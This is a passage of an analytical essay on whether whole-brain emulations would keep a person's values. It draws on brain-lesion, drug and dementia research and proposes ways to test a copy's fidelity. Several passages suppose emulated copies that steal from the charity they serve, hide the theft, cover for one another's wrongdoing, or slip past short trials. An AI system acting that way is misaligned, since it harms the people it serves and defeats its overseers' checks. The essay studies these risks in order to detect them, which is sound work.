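Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007, *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*) tested six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, much the same area that EVR had lost. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Their skin conductance did not change normally when they saw emotionally charged pictures, and five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy volunteers. Everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 imaginary choices.

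| Type of choice | Number | Example | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | A practical decision | Like everyone else |
| Moral but impersonal | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | Like everyone else |
| Personal, with an easy answer | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, like almost everyone else |
| Personal, with a hard answer | 13 | Smothering a baby to save a number of people | Yes more often than either comparison group, on all 13 |

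On the hard choices, patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy volunteers and 5.4 times those of people with damage elsewhere. If a person agreed to 30 per cent of such choices, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise this to about 67 per cent. There were only six patients, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, and the difference from the healthy volunteers was only just statistically significant.

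Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit rules. They knew that it is wrong to harm people and better to save more lives. These rules settle the easy cases, but in the hard ones the patients lacked the feeling that usually holds people back. A copy with the same change would be inaccurate even if the patients' answers were better, as some philosophers would say, because the original would not have smothered the baby.

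Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that the study had put some of the scenarios in the wrong categories. The researchers reanalysed their data using the critics' categories and reached the same conclusion (*Koenigs et al. reply*, 2008). Quinlan and Cohen make a more basic objection to this kind of research in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025). They argue that calling a yes "utilitarian" assumes that people reason in one of two ways, that each way always leads to one particular answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. Someone who answered at random would also say yes half the time.

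*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a method for separately estimating, from a person's answers, how much she cares about consequences, how much she cares about moral rules, and how reluctant she is to act at all. Researchers vary whether an act does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or demands it. Quinlan and Cohen think this method keeps some of the same assumptions. Their criticism matters less for an emulation project than for a theory of moral reasoning, because the patients' answers differed from other people's whatever the reason. But the makers of a faulty copy would need to know the reason to repair it, since a copy that has become less hesitant to act has a different fault from one that no longer minds hurting people.

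The same damage affects how people judge others. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, reported that such patients have trouble judging intended harm. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* damage, describes them as judging mainly by the outcome and neglecting intent. If a colleague tried to steal the tenants' deposits and failed because the bank was closed, a copy with this damage might see little wrong with it.

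Damage to the hippocampus, which people usually associate with memory, has the opposite effect on the hard personal choices. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, patients with this damage said yes to them significantly less often than healthy people did. So a project could not safely assume that an error in the memory system would only make the copy forgetful.

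Frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, has effects more like those of ventromedial damage. Patients often lose empathy, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several studies in which these patients were more willing to harm one person to save others. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of patients with one of three diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Relatives of those with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change. Moral changes predicted these answers much better than memory loss did.

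The relatives were judging identity, and exhausted carers may not be impartial. But they had known the patients for decades, and they missed the patients' moral character most. A project that checked its copy mainly by asking about the original's childhood would be testing memory when it should be testing moral character.

### When drugs change conduct

A drug matches Yudkowsky's serotonin example more closely than an injury does, because it alters the same chemistry in many places at once. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that leaves more serotonin at synapses. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, the opposite of the effect of ventromedial damage. They also rejected fewer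 unfair offers in a bargaining game.

Those answers were about imaginary harm, but the team later found a similar effect with real electric shocks. Volunteers who had taken citalopram gave up more money to spare other people or themselves from shocks. So if a copy's synapses released too much serotonin, it might become too scrupulous rather than psychopathic. That could also be a fault, since a bookkeeper sometimes has to write to a tenant about overdue rent. The experiments were small and used single doses, so they give little evidence of what the same change would do over a year.

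Researchers have much more data on dopamine agonists, which stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The DOMINION study, a large survey of North American patients published in 2010, found that these problems were more common among those taking the drugs.

Later studies have found similar results. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) assessed 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took dopamine agonists, 15.4 per cent showed signs of an impulse-control disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of the 217 who did not. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they caused about one extra case for every 12 people who took them.

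Doctors had chosen which patients took the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But two other findings make it more likely that the drugs caused the impulse control problems. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) found more of these symptoms in people who took the drugs for hormonal disorders, so Parkinson's disease cannot be the whole explanation.

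Estimates of how common the problem is depend heavily on what researchers count. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, interviewed 217 people in Shanghai and had a specialist check the possible cases, which left nine confirmed, or about 4 per cent. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* used a questionnaire and reported symptoms in 42 of 90 Brazilian patients, or 47 per cent, and half of those 42 were binge eaters. Anyone setting a tolerance for emulations would face the same difficulty, because copies could look nearly perfect or badly flawed depending on how much extra snacking, for example, the project counts as a change in character.

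It is also debatable whether a compulsive gambler's values have changed. He may hate what he is doing and want to stop, in which case his choices have changed although his considered opinion of gambling hasn't. Values here include what a person would act on, so a copy with this fault would fail. But it would probably report the problem, which would make it easier to help than a copy that had come to approve of gambling with the charity's money.

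### People who changed very little

Many people keep their character through changes to the brain that sound far worse than a modelling error. Discover's *The Man With Half a Brain* describes a patient known as Roger, who suffered massive brain damage and could no longer form new memories. Nearly three decades later he was still the cheerful man he had been, and showed interest, amusement and excitement. His only other reported oddities were an insatiable appetite and a habit of collecting everyday objects. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) also describes him and, as its title indicates, reports that he still had a sense of himself.

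This is good evidence that something recognisable can survive even if some parts of the brain are wrong, but it is weaker evidence that values can. A good-humoured, self-aware man may still lie, and one who cannot remember new acquaintances has few chances to betray anyone's trust.

Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, became a textbook example of lost character after an explosion drove an iron bar through his head in 1848. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes a description that he would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles after the accident. According to other accounts, he lost all concern for people's feelings. The historian Malcolm Macmillan later showed that there is little first-hand evidence about the case, and that Gage went on to work for years as a coach driver in Chile, a job that required reliability and some tact with passengers. He may have recovered much of what he had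 lost.

Most people who take mind-altering drugs do not change dramatically either. About 85 per cent of the patients on dopamine agonists in Luxembourg showed no sign of a compulsion. Millions of people take antidepressants without seeming like different people to their friends. Personality does shift a little: in a 2009 trial, Tony Tang and colleagues found that the antidepressant paroxetine made people less neurotic and more outgoing than a placebo did. That change is far milder than one that leads to theft, and most patients would probably welcome it.

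Susceptibility also varies from person to person. In the Spanish study, the Parkinson's patients who developed compulsions were more likely to have been impulsive before they fell ill. A copy of someone who had never been tempted by gambling might therefore survive a dopamine error that would ruin another person's copy.

However, part of this resilience comes from the brain correcting itself. When a drug blocks some of a neuron's receptors, the neuron often makes more of them, and a person who gets drunk is usually herself again within two days. These corrections depend on genes and proteins that most brain models leave out. A copy that couldn't make them might start with the bookkeeper's character but be unable to recover it after a disturbance.

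### Errors that build up

The forum writer who estimated the cost of running an emulation also proposed an explanation for this mixed evidence. On this view, the moment-to-moment signalling between neurons is robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and talk. The learning rules seem much more sensitive, because small molecular differences can affect how people learn and feel. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, stop people from forming memories, and going without sleep interferes with making proteins that help fix memories in place. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules would still be coherent, but it might gradually become more like the person the original would be after years on a drug.

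The evidence doesn't cleanly support this distinction, because the cases of robust signalling mostly involve damage in one place, while the cases of sensitive learning involve chemicals that reach the whole brain. Signalling is also fragile when it changes everywhere. A modest dose of anaesthetic makes a healthy person unconscious, and benzodiazepines also act on signalling within minutes. The forum writer also cites a common variant in the gene for an enzyme called COMT, which is supposed to alter how people think. Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled many studies of that variant in a 2008 review and found little effect on most mental tests.

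The distinction still matters in practice because the two kinds of error would show at different times. If signalling were badly wrong throughout the model, the copy would have seizures or talk nonsense, and its makers would notice on the first day. An error in learning would have no effect at first, because the copy would not yet have learned anything new.

Dopamine shows how such an error could work. Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when something turns out better than expected and briefly fire less when it turns out worse. The brain uses both signals to adjust what it seeks and avoids. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors through the pauses, so a person taking one may learn too little from bad outcomes and, for example, keep gambling despite losses. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients learned more from good outcomes when they were on their medication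 and more from bad ones when off it.

Now suppose that the bookkeeper's reluctance to cut corners stands at 100. Every day, the time she saves by small shortcuts lowers it by 1 per cent and the trouble they cause raises it by 1 per cent, so it stays at 100. Her copy learns 10 per cent less from trouble, which raises its reluctance by only 0.9 per cent, so its reluctance falls by 0.1 per cent a day. After a month it is at 97, a change nobody would notice, but after a year it is at 69.

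In a real brain, some other process might counteract this decline. If it closed half a per cent of the gap to the original level each day, the copy's reluctance would stop falling at about 83. But the modellers would have to get that process right too.

The figures are invented, but something similar seems to happen to patients. Dopamine agonists act on the brain within hours, yet when Binck and colleagues followed 156 of their patients for two years, compulsive behaviour became steadily more common among those taking the drugs. Stopping may help. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most compulsive behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking the drugs than in those still on them. But the survey did not follow the same people over time, so it is not evidence that those who stopped had recovered.

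Childhood brain injuries suggest that learning is also how people acquire decent values. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up were more likely than any other group, including those injured as adults, to approve of self-serving acts such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured as adults had apparently learned their scruples before the injury and kept them. A copy of an adult would also start with scruples already learned. But if its learning was faulty, it might handle familiar temptations well and never develop scruples about new questions, such as what it owes to other copies of itself.

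The required accuracy therefore depends on how long the copy runs. A frozen emulation that its makers reset after every task would need only an accurate starting state. A copy meant to work for ten years would also need learning rules accurate enough to keep their accumulated errors within the tolerance over that time.

### How far patients can stand in for copies

Each kind of patient resembles a copy with a different modelling mistake. EVR is like a copy with a small region missing, which careful makers would probably avoid. They are more likely to get one equation wrong and apply it to every cell of a given type, and people on drugs are a better guide to the effects of that. Frontotemporal dementia may be the best guide to errors in the copy's learning rules, because it begins with faulty proteins in individual cells and takes years to change the person. But it also kills neurons, which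 a wrong learning rule would not necessarily do.

The evidence from patients probably makes copying look safer than it is. Companies don't sell drugs that drive most users mad, so these studies only cover drugs that people tolerate fairly well. Volunteers with brain damage have survived it and are well enough to answer 50 questions. Modelling errors would not be screened in this way. They could also put the copy into states that no living brain can reach, so studies of patients couldn't show what would happen.

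Unlike doctors, the makers could adjust the model until it matched recordings of the original's living brain, which would remove many of the larger errors. But the adjustments would work best for situations like those in the recordings, which would not include the bookkeeper deciding whether to rob the charity.

A model that includes only the wiring and the timing of each neuron's signals is probably too coarse to preserve a person's values for long. Citalopram and the dopamine agonists change what some people do without changing the number of neurons or, at first, the connections between them. The model would need to represent serotonin, dopamine and similar chemicals, and the different receptors they act on. This corresponds to the metabolite and protein levels on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. None of the evidence from patients requires anything finer, such as the position of every molecule.

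The makers might not have to simulate each protein, because a few extra numbers for each cell could perhaps sum up what its receptors do. But they could choose those numbers well only if the scan had recorded the receptors, so they should record much more than they plan to simulate. Electron microscopes cannot tell different receptors apart, and expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, can so far label only about 20 kinds of molecule in the same piece. Neither method can recover how the person's dopamine rose and fell when she was tempted or ashamed, so researchers would have to measure that while she was alive.

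## Deciding whether values need a more exact copy than work does

Suppose the copy of the bookkeeper has kept the charity's accounts for a month without a mistake. If a copy detailed enough to do her job well is also detailed enough to preserve her values, the trustees don't need to worry about whether it has her scruples. But if preserving values takes more detail, the trustees have learned very little about its scruples from that month.

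### Competing predictions

In the short article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) accepted that a sufficiently exact emulation would keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought cruder technology would probably come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind", like the "distorted emulation" in his book of the same year.

In the book, Bostrom pointed out that emulation only has to capture enough of the brain to do intellectual work, and that much of the biological detail is irrelevant to that. Some of that detail could still matter for other things, so an emulation that does intellectual work well could be distorted in many other ways. However, his main reason for the prediction is that people usually get things to work imperfectly before they get them to work perfectly. That is a good reason to expect flaws in the first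 copies, but it doesn't show that the flaws will be in their values. An imperfect copy might, for example, lose the original person's French but keep her moral values.

Some supporters of emulation on LessWrong, an online forum, have argued that a brain copy that works at all should have roughly the right motives, because the same copying produces both the abilities and the motives. They think developers would therefore have much less opportunity to neglect safety and still get a capable machine than if they built an AI from scratch. They accept that copying might cause some damage, but expect it to be less severe than the faults of such an AI.

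A commenter in another forum discussion, *How good an emulation is required?*, suggests why there might be little middle ground between an obviously faulty copy and a convincing one. Suppose every interaction between simulated neurons contains a small error. If the errors compound, the copy will seem inhuman within minutes. If the brain's own feedback suppresses them, nobody will be able to tell the copy from the original. The commenter thought it unlikely that errors would build up too slowly for anyone to notice at first, but admitted that this was an intuition backed by one introductory course in neuroscience.

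Others have given reasons to expect a sudden jump. Bostrom's book describes a model that behaves like a brain having a seizure until researchers fix the last serious fault, and then it might "snap" into coherent wakefulness. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of somebody else's technology. Better lock-picking produces nothing until the door opens, and then everything inside becomes available at once.

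However, feedback holds a system at its set point even if the set point is wrong. A thermostat set to the wrong temperature will keep a house at that temperature. If the modellers got the bookkeeper's normal dopamine level wrong, the copy's feedback could keep dopamine at the wrong level. The Parkinson's patients described earlier are the kind of middle case that the commenter thought unlikely. They were coherent, but their conduct had changed: they gambled compulsively while taking their medication.

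A reply in the same discussion made a similar point, comparing an imperfect copy to someone who is tired, drunk or emotional. The commenter answered that drugs mostly act on the brain "on its own terms", whereas a modelling error could distort the rules by which it processes information. That may be true, but it is hardly reassuring, because nobody has shown that such an error must wreck the copy at once, though it might.

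James Miller, in *Singularity Rising*, is more optimistic because brains are tough. A person who is hit, has a brain infected with parasites or is exposed to a change in temperature will probably go on thinking much as before. He concludes that a mind has an excellent chance of surviving the move to a computer, though he warns that the move might introduce changes that brains never had a chance to evolve protection against.

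A parasite may change what an animal values in a way that a test of its abilities could easily miss. In 2000, Manuel Berdoy and colleagues reported that rats infected with *Toxoplasma* lost their aversion to the smell of cats, and that some were attracted to it. Later researchers have disagreed about whether infected rodents lose this one fear or become bolder in general. Either way, the animals can still find food and get around.

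Someone could also argue that copying values requires less detail than copying skills. Almost everyone feels shame, grows attached to other people and dislikes being disliked. Genes build much of the machinery for this in roughly the same way in every brain, so modellers could study it in many people and use what they learned to correct a poor scan of one person. These motives might also depend on the overall strength of a few signals, whereas the bookkeeper's accounting depends on connection strengths peculiar to her.

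Even a coarse copy would have to include the right parts of the brain. In Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, Anders Sandberg complains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea of emulation ignores the "subcortical mess of motivations", meaning the drives that come from below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation could cover only a region such as the cortex. A project that emulated only the cortex might model the bookkeeper's accounting very well but leave out much of what makes her care about the tenants.

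The bigger problem with this argument is that embezzlers have the same machinery, since they also feel shame and love their children. The bookkeeper differs from them in the relative strength of her motives and in what she has learned to be ashamed of. These are probably as particular to her as her accounting skills. A coarse copy might therefore have recognisably human motives without having hers. This would still be much better than arbitrary goals, but the makers would have wasted their effort in choosing her.

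For one particular person's values, Bostrom's prediction looks the most likely. A coherent copy can still have the wrong values, even if the all-or-nothing argument is right that a copy will be either coherent or obviously broken. Values may also need different detail from skills, whether or not they need more. The bookkeeper's skills depend heavily on individual connections, while her scruples may depend more on chemicals that the model could omit without spoiling her arithmetic. A project that stopped adding detail once the copy could do her job might lose her values, even if preserving them would have taken less detail overall.

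### Why good work is weak evidence

An employer mostly cares about the average quality of a bookkeeper's work. If she enters an invoice twice, the accounts won't match the bank's records at the end of the month, and she can correct the entry. A copy of her that had forgotten how sales tax works could take a course, and would probably ask for one because it would keep getting stuck.

Damage to the copy's values might affect only a handful of decisions, and if it leads her to steal, she will try to hide the theft. Values also have no equivalent of the bank's records to check against. If the copy forgives a tenant's debt, nobody can look up whether the original would have, and the original is no longer there to ask. The copy may not notice that a value is missing, or may not want it back.

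Retraining does not solve this problem. The trustees could correct the copy whenever they disapproved of what it did, and eventually it might behave just as they wished. But they would be teaching it their own values, and the reason for copying her was that nobody knew how to put values into a machine reliably.

The discussion in *How good an emulation is required?* began with an article about video game emulators, the programs that let modern computers run old console games. A rough emulator runs most games well and fails on a few. On many such emulators, a *Speedy Gonzales* game played normally until the player pressed a switch in a late level, then froze. Anyone who had tested only the early levels would have thought the emulator was fine.

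One participant proposed judging emulations that operate heavy machinery by their accident rates. If human drivers of asphalt spreaders had one serious accident every 10,000 hours, emulations that had one every 100 hours would need stricter tests, while emulations that had one every million hours would hardly be worth improving further. This approach is sensible for asphalt spreaders because serious accidents are hard to hide and people agree on what counts as one.

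The same participant similarly suggested that emulations working on AI safety should be less prone to mental disorders than people are. About a third of people have such a disorder at some point, which the participant converted to roughly one case per 100,000 days of human life. The participant wanted experts to check this figure. Even if it is correct, meeting this standard wouldn't show that a copy has the right values, since a perfectly sane copy could have the wrong ones.

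This does not prove that values are harder to copy than skills. A copy made with just enough detail to keep the books might happen to have the bookkeeper's exact values, though the trustees could not tell from the books. But when errors are rare, hidden and harmful, the makers need a stricter tolerance, which will usually require a better model.

### A decision that hardly ever comes up

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose one decision in 100,000 offers a serious chance to abuse the charity's trust. The original would take 0.1 per cent of these chances, while her copy, which has a slight fault, would take 1 per cent. They behave identically in every other decision. The copy makes 100 decisions every day.

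| | Decisions | Chances to abuse trust | Expected abuses at the original's rate | Expected abuses at the copy's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day trial of one copy | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| One copy for a year | 36,500 | 0.365 | 0.000365 | 0.00365 |
| A thousand copies for a year | 36,500,000 | 365 | 0.365 | 3.65 |

The trial has about a 1 per cent chance of including a serious temptation, and the copy would resist it 99 times out of 100. The charity would therefore have to run about 10,000 such trials to expect to catch the fault once. If the copy's bookkeeping had become ten times worse instead, with mistakes in 10 per cent of entries, someone checking the first 100 would expect to find ten mistakes rather than one.

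In a single copy, the fault hardly matters, because it would cause only about one extra abuse every 300 years. A thousand copies with the fault would commit between three and four abuses a year on average, compared with about one every three years if they had kept her values. So how accurately values must be copied depends partly on how many copies will run and how much harm each could do.

How much the makers could learn from a year without a known abuse depends on how many abuses come to light. If all of them did, the chance of such a year would be about 69 per cent at the original's rate and only 3 per cent at the copy's, so a clean year would be good evidence that the copies were sound. If people discovered only one abuse in ten, the chances would be 96 and 69 per cent, and a clean year would be very weak evidence.

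These averages also don't show the danger that copies of one person share the same faults. If a flaw in the payment software tempted all 1,000 copies on the same morning and they all decided the same way, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all of them would steal, leaving no honest copy to raise the alarm.

Copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, but they might still be loyal to one another and so might not be independent. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy in such a group might cover up another member's theft even if it did not steal anything itself.

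In the example, the fault made the copy less honest, but it could instead have made the copy more scrupulous, as a serotonin drug did to some volunteers. The trial would have missed that change too. Most ten-day trials would also miss a copy that took half its chances to be dishonest, because no such chance would arise in that time.

### Stopping at a copy that works

Commercial pressure would make it tempting to stop adding detail too soon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that computing has become cheap enough to run a copy for $30 an hour, and that the extra detail needed to preserve the bookkeeper's values would add $3 an hour. A thousand copies working eight hours a day, every day, would run for 2.92 million hours a year. The extra detail would cost $8.76 million a year and prevent about 3.3 abuses, at roughly $2.7 million each.

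If an average abuse cost the owner $100,000, the owner would save a lot of money by tolerating the abuses. If each abuse cost $10 million, paying for the detail would make sense, but only if the owner bore the loss. If the loss fell on tenants who never found out, the owner would have no financial reason to prevent it.

The first question in *How good an emulation is required?* was whether it is better to emulate one person faithfully or ten people with occasional glitches, such as losing the ability to appreciate music. One reply was that it depends on what the emulations are for. A man who wanted more time with his dying wife would probably choose the faithful copy. Someone who wanted mass-produced servants would take the ten, as long as the glitches met industrial safety standards, which would allow the loss of music appreciation but not a violent uprising.

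The market would not always favour crude copies, because people who paid to have themselves or their families emulated would care about character, and their money could support more exact methods. But these customers might be a small part of the market. Employers could also take a copy made for a family and simplify it, and they might remove traits that got in the way of work, such as grief or a wish to go home early. The copy might then be a better worker, but it would no longer have the person's values.

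The incentive could also affect the science. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as a loop in which researchers run a model, see where it fails, and then make the measurements most likely to improve the next one. If researchers counted only poor work as failure, they would keep measuring whatever improved the work. They might never find out which receptors matter when someone is tempted to steal, because getting those receptors wrong would never count as a failure.

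Liability and regulation could make an early stop less attractive. A law could make the owner pay for any serious abuse, or an insurer could charge more for copies made with less detail. But both would need some evidence of how much detail is enough. Without it, an insurer would probably base its prices on the copies' past record, which in the example would look excellent for years.

### When others use the half-finished work

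A project might never get as far as a crude emulation. Bostrom thought the research would probably "spill over" into brain-inspired AI first. Christiano explains in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that as researchers came to understand the brain better, they could reproduce particular human abilities and find principles useful in other AI. Some of this work would be useful long before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a person. Christiano therefore thought a full emulation was somewhat unlikely, unless understanding stayed poor while imaging and computing became good enough to copy a brain anyway.

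Suppose the team copying the bookkeeper discovered how the human cortex learns so much from so few examples. A company could build the same learning rule into a program that sold insurance and reward it for every sale. The company would not need the bookkeeper's shame or her concern for tenants, so it would be unlikely to spend years trying to copy them. The program would have part of her ability to learn but no particular person's values, and it would learn to pursue whatever the company rewarded.

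One critic of emulation research thinks that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, because the research would probably produce something useful to other AI developers before it produced a person. It is much easier to get some of the brain's abilities into a computer than all of them.

The critic also worries that a team might take a shortcut. If it doesn't know how some kind of neuron changes over several hours, it could train an artificial network to fill the gap, adjusting the network until the whole model performed well. Finding a substitute that works would be much easier than finding the process that human brains use. The copy might be just like the bookkeeper for 30 seconds and then gradually become less like her as it learned in ways no human does, though an employer might still be delighted with its work.

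How much this danger matters depends on what other AI can already do. The critic concedes that AI developers have not taken much from neuroscience so far. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, says that knowledge of how to build brain-inspired systems is very limited, and that brain emulations, if anyone ever makes them, will probably arrive in the distant future, after AI as capable as humans, or both. If such AI already existed, brain research would have less to add. Still, according to the critic, a company called Flourish has apparently raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

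Eth hoped to avoid the problem by choosing which tools to develop. He argued that brain-inspired AI mostly requires an understanding of the brain's principles, while emulation requires knowledge of its details and more computing power. He therefore favoured developing tiny probes that could record what happens inside synapses in a living brain, which he thought were nearly essential for emulation. But he also expected the probes to be very useful to neuroscience in general, so they would help brain-inspired AI too.

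Mapping connections may be safer, because a map of the wiring doesn't reveal how the brain learns. But a copy would need accurate learning rules to keep the bookkeeper's scruples for long. Research into those rules would therefore do the most to preserve her values, but it is also some of the most useful research to people who want the brain's abilities without its values.

### What would settle the disagreement

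Researchers could start testing these predictions without copying a human. They could scan a mouse that had recently given birth and learned to run a maze, then build emulations of her at several levels of detail. Running the maze would stand in for a skill, and looking after her pups would stand in for a value.

| Prediction | What researchers would see as they added detail |
|---|---|
| Working copies come before faithful ones | She runs the maze but neglects or attacks her pups, until the model becomes more detailed |
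| Emulation is nearly all-or-nothing | She has seizures or lies still, then runs the maze and cares for her pups at about the same level of detail |
| Values need less detail than skills | She cares for her pups normally but has forgotten the maze |

This experiment would be biased towards finding that values need less detail, because nearly all mouse mothers look after their pups. Researchers should also copy mice that differ from one another. If copies of timid mice were timid and copies of bold mice were bold, the emulations would have preserved individual differences. If every copy had the same average temperament, they would have preserved only what mice have in common.

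Researchers could do something similar with the first human emulations. Once extra detail stopped improving a copy's work, they could keep adding more and watch how the copy behaved in simulated temptations. If its choices kept changing, good work was too low a standard for copying values. If its choices stopped changing, that would be some evidence that the copy had enough detail of the kinds they had added, but details missing from the scan could still matter.

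Copying several people would be more informative than copying one. Suppose ten people had behaved very differently when tempted, but their copies all did their jobs well and gave in to the same temptations about equally often. The makers would then have copied each person's skills but given every copy the same average human character.

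## Testing whether a copy has kept the original's values

If the trustees wanted evidence that the bookkeeper's copy had kept her values, they would have to start collecting it while she was alive. They would record her choices in set situations and measure how much those choices varied between occasions. After the scan, they would put the same situations to the copy, then repeat the tests once it had run for some months.

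### Recording the original

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for testing emulations. A person and their emulation would take the same large battery of standard tests, and the match between their results would serve as a measure of fidelity. The tests cover memory, planning, attention, language, dexterity, social understanding, professional skills and personal memories. The emulation should match the original's scores rather than exceed them, so a dyslexic person's emulation should also be dyslexic.

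Most of these tests measure abilities. EVR, the accountant with the damaged frontal lobes, still did very well on many psychological tests, so a copy with the same impairment might pass most of the battery. The project would have to add a record of the bookkeeper's choices. Some of it exists in her expense claims, her emails to tenants and her colleagues' memories. The project could collect the rest by having her play games for real money and staging small temptations, such as a supplier who refunds the same bill twice.

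The engineers should work without access to part of this record. If they adjusted the model until it reproduced everything she was known to have done, a perfect match would show only that they had adjusted it successfully.

### How much people vary

People do not always give the same answer when asked a moral question twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then asked the same questions again about a week later. They changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember their answers. On average, 14 per cent of the answers reversed, and more than half of the people reversed at least one.

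Few of these reversals look like considered changes of mind. When the volunteers answered a third time, those who had already reversed a judgement were more likely than the others to change their answer.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Volunteers departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time in cases that divided the group. In the larger of the two experiments, they did so 1 per cent of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed about a case.

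Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less the two models agreed. Some participants had started to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. People can also change their view during a conversation. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be.

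This variation limits how well any copy can score. Suppose the bookkeeper gives her usual answer to a hard question 86 per cent of the time, and her answers on different days are independent. A perfect copy would do the same, so the two would agree only about 76 per cent of the time, and a test that required 95 per cent agreement would reject the copy.

A better test would compare how often the original and the copy give each answer, but this takes many trials. If a faulty copy gave the original's usual answer 76 per cent of the time instead of 86, the project would need roughly 240 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

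Questions that the original always answers the same way test a copy much more efficiently, because even one or two different answers would be suspicious. But almost everyone gives the same answer to most of these questions, so a copy with average human values would pass too. The most useful questions are those she always answers the same way but other people answer differently. For example, she might always report a colleague's padded expenses when most of her friends would let it go. Such questions may be hard to find, because people in the kidney experiments were most consistent on the cases where they all agreed.

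### Putting the same situations to the copy

Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation would itself change a person's needs, desires and goals. They therefore suggest testing the copy immediately after the upload, before it has time to rethink its life. At that point, a difference from the original is more likely to come from a copying error.

The copy would remember taking the tests as a human, and might repeat its old answers to be consistent. Changing the names and details in the questions would help. The makers could also restart the copy from the same saved state and ask the same question hundreds of times, which nobody could do with the original. But all those answers would come from the same morning, after the same night's sleep. If the makers had tested the original over several months, they would have to start the copy from many different states to compare the two.

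Linssen and Koene mainly want the tests to help makers choose between designs. Makers must choose how long each time step in the simulation is, how precisely to store each number, and how many compartments to divide each neuron into. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computing needed, but if the steps are too long, neurons start to fire together in a way that real ones do not. For all these choices, makers can compare a coarser version of the copy, which needs less computing, with a finer one. If the two make the same decisions, the coarser version is probably good enough.

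This method settles trade-offs between two versions of a model, but it doesn't show that either version matches the bookkeeper. If both left out the same dopamine receptor, they could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The tests also come too late to settle what the scan should have recorded. Linssen and Koene say it is unclear which tests are necessary or what scores would be adequate, and call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". The trustees would therefore have to set the pass mark for honesty themselves.

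### Replicas made from language models

Nobody can try this procedure on a human emulation, but researchers have done something similar with language models. They give a model a lot of information about one person, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which simulated each person. In the early results, these replicas matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This famous figure is easily misread as the share of answers the replicas got right.

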